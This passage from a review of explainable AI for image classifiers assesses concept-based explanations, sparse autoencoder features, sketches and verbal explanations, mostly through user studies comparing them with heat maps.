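A channel that seems to represent one concept in its examples may also respond to others. Achtibat and colleagues found that a network classified one photograph as "safe" partly because of a watermark, to which several channels responded. One of them, channel 361, also responded to similar watermarks in photographs of whistles, mops and can openers. But the network used the same channel for a puma's whiskers and for spider webs. A developer who named it "watermark" and deleted it to remove the shortcut might also make the network worse at recognising pumas.

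Concept vectors also mix patterns. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* describes a "CEO" vector learned from photographs of chief executives. When the researchers used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the executives in the photographs wore suits. The vector represented whatever the photographs had in common, including clothing as well as the job.

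*Explaining Explainability* (2024) finds that these vectors can be entangled with other concepts, inconsistent from one layer to another, and dependent on position. They can depend on position because TCAV gives each position in the picture its own entries in the vector. If the stripes in the examples are mostly on the left, the vector may represent stripes on the left. ConEx avoids this by averaging over positions.

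A concept may also need more than one channel to represent it. Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025), in *CE-FAM*, found that the channel that best matched a concept varied from picture to picture, so they combine many channels for each concept.

Researchers disagree about how serious this mixing is. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the jumbled units of early image networks resulted mostly from fixable design faults and weak tools, rather than from superposition. In an improved version of one such network, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret. If this holds generally, researchers could study units directly, as Achtibat and colleagues do, without first training an autoencoder. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis. In the reply *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters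 (2026) finds the work well reasoned but points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories can check whether it applies to those laboratories' models.

### When the name or the examples mislead

Even a concept that represents a single pattern can have the wrong name. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that names such as "red spot" reflect their subjective understanding of the examples. In an example from CRAFT, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel", and a heat map didn't explain why. CRAFT found two influential concepts, which the researchers called "dirt" and "ski pants". They suggest that the network had learned to associate shovels with people in ski pants clearing snow. This explanation is plausible and far more informative than the heat map. But the second concept might instead be thick pale fabric, or legs standing on rough ground, and we would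 expect different mistakes on other photographs depending on which it is.

Software can choose the names instead. CE-FAM trains an extra branch of the classifier to imitate CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and then tries to locate the part of the picture that led to each word. On average, only about 15 per cent of the weight of its maps fell inside the regions people had marked for the concept, slightly more than with two earlier methods. Many of the regions are small, which makes a high figure hard to reach, but a viewer could easily see the right word attached to the wrong place.

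Chiaburu and colleagues adapted a test from work on language models to check automatically generated names for sparse autoencoder features. Software captions each patch of a picture. A language model reads the captions of patches from five pictures that strongly activate a feature, along with the activations, and names the feature by guessing what it stands for. A language model then uses this name to predict the activations in ten other pictures. They score the name by how closely the predictions match the real activations.

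The researchers compared this score with standard measures of autoencoders, such as how accurately they copy the activations and how few features are active at once. The standard measures did not correlate with the score or with one another. An autoencoder may therefore do well on them and still have features that nobody can name. Its training rewards accurate copies and few active features, but neither guarantees that the features correspond to anything people recognise.

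Apicella and colleagues objected that when a method shows examples without a name, the viewer must work out what the examples share and then find it in the photograph. CRAFT and concept relevance propagation make the concept easier to find by marking its position. They also narrow down what the examples might share by showing only the relevant piece of each one.

Varied examples narrow down what the model recognised more than similar ones do. Red patches from a bird, a car and a flower share little except their colour, so a viewer can rule out shape and texture. Twelve patches of red fox fur share colour, texture and the animal they came from, so they don't help a viewer choose between these properties any more than the bright area of a heat map does.

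## Do people understand parts, concepts, drawings or words better than heat maps?

Explanations built from concepts have helped people predict the outputs of one biased image classifier much better than heat maps did, but they have failed to help with other classifiers. Most studies of parts, concepts and drawings measured something easier, such as whether people recognise the pieces of an explanation or which explanation they like best. An explanation can do well on both measures without helping people predict how the model will behave.

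### Predicting a network from its concepts

CRAFT describes a network's activity as a sum of concepts, and shows people what each concept looks like and where it appears in a photograph. Fel and colleagues tested whether it helps people predict a network's answers, using the same procedure Colin and colleagues had used for heat maps. One group saw the full explanations, another saw the concepts without the maps that locate them in each photograph, and a third saw concepts from ACE, the older method that groups similar segments.

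The table gives people's average accuracy over three sessions, with the published utility scores in brackets:

| What people studied | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs and answers only | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| The best heat maps for the task | 82.5% (1.34) | 85.0% (1.13) | 60.0% (1.00) |
| ACE | 71.0% (1.15) | 78.6% (1.05) | 47.0% (0.78) |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8% (1.38) | 84.6% (1.12) | 52.8% (0.88) |
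| CRAFT, concepts and their maps | 94.5% (1.53) | 86.1% (1.15) | 52.2% (0.87) |

CRAFT's result for huskies and wolves is the best evidence that concepts can improve on heat maps. The network in that test relied on the background, and people who saw CRAFT's full explanations predicted nearly 95 per cent of its answers, 12 percentage points more than people who saw Grad-CAM maps. Concepts alone gave only a small advantage over Grad-CAM, and adding CRAFT's maps raised accuracy by another 10 points, which fits the idea that people need to know both where the evidence is and what it is. But people with CRAFT also had more material to study, and nobody tested ordinary heat maps with a similar set of example pictures.

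On leaves, CRAFT's lead over the best heat maps was about one point, which could easily be due to chance. On foxes, the concepts seem to have done harm, because people who saw them did 7 to 13 points worse than people who saw no explanations. People who saw ACE's concepts did worse than if they had named the right animal every time, which would have matched the network's answer on only about half of the photographs. Perhaps the concepts suggested a rule that the network did not follow.

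The figures for heat maps and for people without explanations are identical to those Colin and colleagues had already published, so Fel and colleagues seem to have recruited new groups for the concepts and compared them with the old groups. The old and new groups may have differed in ways unrelated to the explanations. That is unlikely to account for a gap of 12 points, but it is another reason to ignore a gap of one point.

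### When examples are enough

Pictures shown with a network's answers are a demanding baseline for explanations, because people can learn a lot from examples. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), a study of 240 people, Leon Sixt and colleagues compared this baseline with more elaborate explanations. They generated the pictures by computer, which let them control the attributes a network relied on and check whether people identified the right ones.

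Some participants saw concepts, some saw only pictures and the network's predictions, and others saw counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change for the network to give a different answer. People who saw only pictures and predictions identified the relevant attributes better than people who saw concepts. People who saw counterfactual images did about as well overall as those who saw only pictures and predictions, but identified some attributes more accurately.

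Like CRAFT's test, this one measured understanding, and concepts did worse. The kind of attribute may explain part of the difference. A few crops of snow are enough to suggest that a husky classifier relies on snow, because snow is a separate thing with a name. Crops are less useful for an attribute that varies gradually or affects a whole object, such as how far an animal bends its body. A counterfactual image can show such an attribute by changing only that attribute.

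### Do people recognise the concepts?

People can't use a concept if they can't tell what it is, and several studies test this step by itself.

Fel and colleagues showed 36 machine-learning experts and 37 laypeople sets of five crops from photographs of one class. Four crops showed the same CRAFT concept, and participants had to find the fifth. Experts succeeded 70.2 per cent of the time and laypeople 61.1 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. When CRAFT split jumbled concepts into narrower ones, experts' accuracy rose to 74.8 per cent and laypeople's to 67.0 per cent, but only the improvement for laypeople was significant.

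In a second task, participants saw a crop and decided whether it fitted better with the original concept or the narrower one. They chose the narrower concept about three quarters of the time. This is unsurprising, because the crop belonged to both groups and the pictures in the narrower group should be more alike.

Both tasks show that the crops for a concept look alike to people. But someone could find the odd one out by its colour without knowing what the network does with the other four.

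Elisha and colleagues used a harder task to test ConEx, the method that gets its concepts from a language model. They compared it with ACE and with MCD, another method that finds concepts automatically. Each of the 58 participants saw photographs with one concept highlighted. For each photograph they chose the matching concept from five candidates for the same class, each represented by ten example pictures. They could choose up to three candidates if they were unsure, or none. They also said which candidates they could recognise, and described those in one or two words:

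| | ACE | MCD | ConEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 58.5% | 34.3% | 72.1% |
| Concepts that people said they recognised | 49.5% | 62.3% | 70.5% |
| Similarity of different people's descriptions of one concept | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

The similarity scores come from software that compares the meanings of words. Ideally, people use similar words for the same concept and different words for different concepts. ConEx scored best on every measure.

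The results for MCD suggest that asking people whether they recognise a concept is a poor test of whether they do. People said they recognised 62 per cent of MCD's concepts but matched only 34 per cent correctly. They said they recognised fewer of ACE's concepts but correctly matched more.

ConEx had an advantage in this comparison because each of its concepts begins as a phrase that people understand, so they would be expected to recognise the results. In a further study, people rated ConEx's concepts 8.5 out of 10 for how well they corresponded to the class. A high rating was also to be expected here, because the language model had listed the concepts as attributes of that class. The rating doesn't measure whether the network relied on a concept, since "snow" would deserve a low rating for "wolf" even if the network used it.

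None of the participants saw an ordinary heat map or predicted what the network would answer, so the study cannot show that ConEx's concepts explain a decision better than a heat map does. It does support the claim that they are easier to recognise than the concepts from two similar methods.

### Predicting a single feature

In a September 2026 study, Chiaburu and colleagues tested whether people could predict the activity of two features that a sparse autoencoder had learned from photographs of birds. One feature responded to bare branches and the other to water.

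For each feature, participants studied five photographs, each divided into 16 squares. Each square had a score of 0, 1 or 2 for how active the feature was there. They wrote down what they thought the feature stood for, then predicted the scores of the squares in ten new photographs. The researchers measured the correlation between the predictions and the real scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

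| Feature | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Water | 0.63 | 0.88 |

Most people correctly identified both features, but their predictions were still far from perfect. Someone who correctly names a feature "branches" still has to guess whether it responds to a thin twig, and how strongly it responds to a branch that fills only a corner of a square. Viewers of a heat map similarly have to guess the rule behind a bright area.

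People in general may find the task harder than these figures suggest. The researchers excluded 5 of the 21 participants because their descriptions of both features were missing or very vague. Some of the five may not have tried, but others may have been unable to work out what the features were. The two features were also among the most active of the 12,288 that the autoencoder could learn.

Chiaburu and colleagues use a language model to score features automatically, and they ran the study partly to check it. Across 14 photographs, its scores had a correlation of 0.62 with people's scores. With so few photographs, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. This is some support for using a language model to screen large numbers of features, but it doesn't justify leaving people out.

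Participants learned nothing about a decision, because the researchers had not attached a classifier to the network. Predicting where a feature will be active is a step towards understanding a model, but nobody tested the remaining step, which is learning what the model does with that feature.

### Which maps people prefer

ShapBPT and MorphoSHAP score regions or shapes instead of concepts, and their developers asked people which maps they found most helpful.

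Rashid and colleagues showed 20 people four photographs each, with four heat maps of every photograph. Participants ranked the maps by how much they helped in understanding the network's prediction:

| Method | Ranked first | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| SHAP with rectangles | 6% | 3.24 |

Rashid and colleagues conclude that people find ShapBPT's explanations the most useful. But nobody used the maps to do a task, so the study measured only which maps looked helpful. ShapBPT's regions follow the outlines of objects, while Grad-CAM's are blurred and the rectangles cut across those outlines. People may have preferred ShapBPT's maps simply because they picked out the object neatly.

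In Prabhakaran and colleagues' study of MorphoSHAP, 43 participants named the object in photographs masked to show only the parts selected by an explanation. They also saw several explanations side by side and chose the easiest to interpret.

| Method | Objects named correctly | Chosen as the best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% | 24.6% |
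| SHAP with rectangles | 81.6% | Not given |

People were most accurate with Grad-CAM but liked it least. In the naming task, they were almost as accurate with MorphoSHAP, and they answered fastest with it, taking a median of 6.8 seconds per picture.

Prabhakaran and colleagues call the naming task forward simulation, but participants named the object in the photograph rather than predicting the network's answer. If a network recognised a boat by the water around it, the task would be easier with a mask that wrongly showed the boat than with one that correctly showed the water. A mask that hides less of the picture also makes the task easier. The task therefore measures how recognisable the visible parts are, which Müller and colleagues also measured with their fragments of lighthouses and dining rooms.

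### Letting people correct the concepts

A concept bottleneck model lets people change its explanation, which most explanations don't allow. The model first predicts a list of concepts that people have defined, such as "plaque" or "scale" for a skin condition, and then works out its answer from the list. A doctor who thinks the model has wrongly detected a plaque can change that entry and see whether the answer changes.

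The developers of these models had shown that such corrections improved accuracy, but in their tests software inserted the correct values. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let people change the concepts with sliders.

In one experiment, 12 doctors with experience in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs. These showed either melanoma, a skin cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model diagnosed seven of the ten correctly. All the doctors saw its concepts and could correct them, and one group also saw heat maps.

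Seven doctors used the sliders a total of 93 times, but only 14 of these changes altered the model's answer. Doctors who made corrections were right 78.6 per cent of the time, compared with 78.0 per cent for those who made none. The group with heat maps did better than the group without them (81.7 per cent compared with 75.0 per cent), but with so few doctors the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). Since every doctor saw the concepts, the experiment cannot show whether the concepts helped.

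Doctors agreed with the model's original answer on 65.6 per cent of the photographs where they used the sliders, and on 81.8 per cent of the others. Furby and colleagues suggest that making corrections helped the doctors to trust the model about as much as they should. But the disagreement could also have come first, because a doctor who already disagrees with the model has more reason to adjust its concepts.

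The other experiment had more participants and a proper comparison. A total of 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model that looked at pictures of the cards. Its concepts included the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. Half of the players had an accurate model. The rest had one that made more mistakes, because it had learned from cards with a partly different design. The table shows how often players made the best move according to a strategy guide:

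| What players had | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Suggested move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Sliders as well, but did not use them | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Sliders as well, and used them | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Players who saw the concepts did better than players who saw only the suggested move (p = 0.042). This is weak evidence that concepts can improve decisions, because Furby and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which looks only for a difference in the expected direction. The more usual two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.08, above the conventional limit of 0.05.

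The ability to correct concepts brought no significant improvement. With the less accurate model, players who used the sliders did much better than players who didn't, but players chose whether to use them, so those who did may have been more attentive or better at blackjack.

Corrections often improved the accuracy of the list of concepts but not of the model's answer. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model and the participants weighted the concepts differently. A person can therefore understand every concept on the list and still not know how the model combines them. People who saw the word weights of a hotel-review classifier had the same difficulty.

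People's ratings of the explanations did not show any of this. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was 0.78 among players who saw the accurate model's concepts and 0.74 among players who had the same model without explanations.

Corrections have worked better in other settings. Furby and colleagues cite a document recommendation system whose accuracy improved by 20 to 47 per cent when people changed its concepts. In another study, people chose which concepts a model should ignore when classifying pictures unlike those in its training data. Their choices worked better than random ones and almost as well as retraining the model. In both cases, people could use their knowledge of the task to make up for something the model lacked.

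### Sketches

A drawing can show the shape of a mouth or the lines beside an eye without the rest of the face. Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *SketchXplain*, use drawings to explain a classifier that sorts photographs of faces into six expressions. The classifier first detects movements of the facial muscles, such as a raised inner eyebrow, and uses them to choose an expression. The sketch then takes shape as follows:

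1. Grad-CAM produces a heat map for each muscle movement. The software combines the maps, giving more weight to the movements that mattered more to the answer.
2. Another network turns the photograph into a detailed line drawing, and the combined heat map fades the lines in unimportant areas.
3. The software places 24 curved strokes along the remaining lines.
4. It adjusts the strokes 1,000 times to make the sketch resemble both the photograph and the name of the predicted expression.

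The last step minimises

L = −cos(s, x) − 0.1 cos(s, y) + 0.01κ

Here s, x and y are lists of numbers that represent the sketch, the photograph and the expression's name. They come from CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text. The cosine is close to 1 when two lists point in nearly the same direction, so minimising L makes the sketch more like the photograph and the name. The last term penalises strokes with high curvature, κ. For the final 30 per cent of the adjustments, the software leaves out the name so that finer details can appear.

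Zhang and colleagues first interviewed 19 people as they identified expressions from photographs, heat maps and several kinds of drawing. People found heat maps unhelpful when they couldn't see the photograph underneath. One person said a sketch helped them notice lines in a face that they had missed before. Others complained that the sketches didn't show where the eyes were looking, or that the fainter strokes were distracting.

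In a larger study, 176 people saw each picture for a fraction of a second, then chose the expression and up to three muscle movements. When the picture appeared for 33 milliseconds, people identified the classifier's answer more often from a SketchXplain drawing than from the original photograph. Accuracy rose with longer viewing times for every kind of picture except plain heat maps.

This shows that people can read the sketches quickly, but not that they understood the classifier better. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they asked people which expression the picture conveyed, not what the classifier would answer.

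A simple outline of the face also beat the photograph at 33 milliseconds. The outline traces standard points on the face, such as the corners of the mouth, and contains no information about what mattered to the classifier, so it works much like a placebo map. If people can recognise an expression just as quickly from an outline, the speed comes from the simplicity of line drawings rather than the explanation.

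The plain heat maps were also a weak comparison, because people saw patches of colour without the face. The researchers included photographs in which a heat map hid the less important areas, which is closer to how people normally use heat maps. They think this version has an unfair advantage because it reveals part of the photograph. But someone who wants to understand a decision would normally see the photograph, so the masked photographs are the more relevant comparison.

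A more serious concern is that the sketch may not reflect the classifier's reasons. Zhang and colleagues say that the method rationalises the prediction and does not describe the classifier's inner workings. The sketch is based partly on the classifier's heat maps, but the formula also adjusts it to match the word for the classifier's answer. If the classifier mistakes a grimace for a smile, the software makes the strokes look more like "happy", and a viewer may see a smile in the sketch that isn't in the photograph. A heat map can also make a wrong answer look reasonable by highlighting the right object, but it doesn't change the shape of anything in the photograph.

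### Explanations in words

Words can name a property, such as a stripe's red color, while a heat map can only highlight where it appears. MorphoSHAP names shapes, but its user study tested people with pictures, and neither of its two tasks required them to use the names.

Some visual cues are also hard to put into words. When Zhang and colleagues asked people how they recognised an expression, the interviewees often pointed at the face or drew on it. One noticed that the skin on a woman's face was "generally expanding outwards" but could not say why that mattered. A written explanation of the same decision would have to leave such cues out or describe them badly.

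Short verbal explanations had mixed results in experiments with people. The blackjack players saw concepts as words and numbers, which seems to have improved their moves. But in Buçinca and colleagues' study of fat in food, people who saw lists of ingredients followed the system's mistakes more often than people who saw pictures of similar plates.

Language models can turn relevance scores into more natural sentences, but tests often use another language model in place of a human reader. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* did this and found that a fluent rewrite of the top-scoring evidence hardly helped the simulated reader. That result gives no reason to think that fluency makes an explanation more informative, though people might react differently.

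A language model can write a fluent explanation that gives the wrong reason, because it can produce plausible reasons whether or not they match the relevance scores. For example, one classifier called an animal a wolf because of the snow behind it. A template that reports the highest relevance scores would mention the snow. A language model given the same scores, the photograph and the classifier's answer might instead cite the animal's pointed ears and thick grey fur, which are typical of wolves and visible in the photograph but were not the reason for the answer.

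Readers are likely to prefer the false explanation because ears seem a much better reason than snow. Schuff and colleagues found signs that people judge highlighted words partly by what would matter to themselves. A heat map of the same decision would at least show a bright area in the wrong place, but a reader who gets only a sentence can't see that anything is wrong.

Researchers could check for this with the verbal equivalent of a placebo map, by giving the language model relevance scores from a different decision and seeing whether its explanation changed. If it still mentioned the ears and the fur, the explanation would reflect general knowledge about wolves rather than the classifier's decision. Such a test can detect an explanation that doesn't depend on the scores, but it can't show that an explanation is true.

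### Researchers who test their own methods

CRAFT, ConEx, ShapBPT, MorphoSHAP and SketchXplain were all tested by their own developers. This is common, but it can affect the results even without dishonesty, because the developers choose the task, the pictures and the competing methods, and know best how to present their own explanations. Müller raised the same concern about the finding that ordinary heat maps did worse in 19 of 25 comparisons with extended versions or other explanations.

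In preference studies, people tend to favour the newest method in the paper that introduces it, so such a win may mean little. People ranked ShapBPT above older methods in a study by its own developers. When Prabhakaran and colleagues compared it with MorphoSHAP, people chose MorphoSHAP more than twice as often.

The evidence for CRAFT is less exposed to this problem. Colin and colleagues had already chosen the networks and task and published the heat-map results, so Fel and colleagues could not adapt the test to suit their method. They also reported that CRAFT failed on foxes. But Colin and Fel worked on both papers, and no outside group has randomly assigned new participants to CRAFT, heat maps or plain examples.

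Furby and colleagues had no new method to promote, and their results were more modest. Concepts gave the blackjack players a small advantage, and corrections had no clear benefit. Their study differed from the others in too many ways to show that the results were more modest because the researchers had nothing to promote. Participants had to make decisions, which a model's advice usually affects more than any explanation of it does, and the dermatology experiment was too small to detect anything but a large effect.
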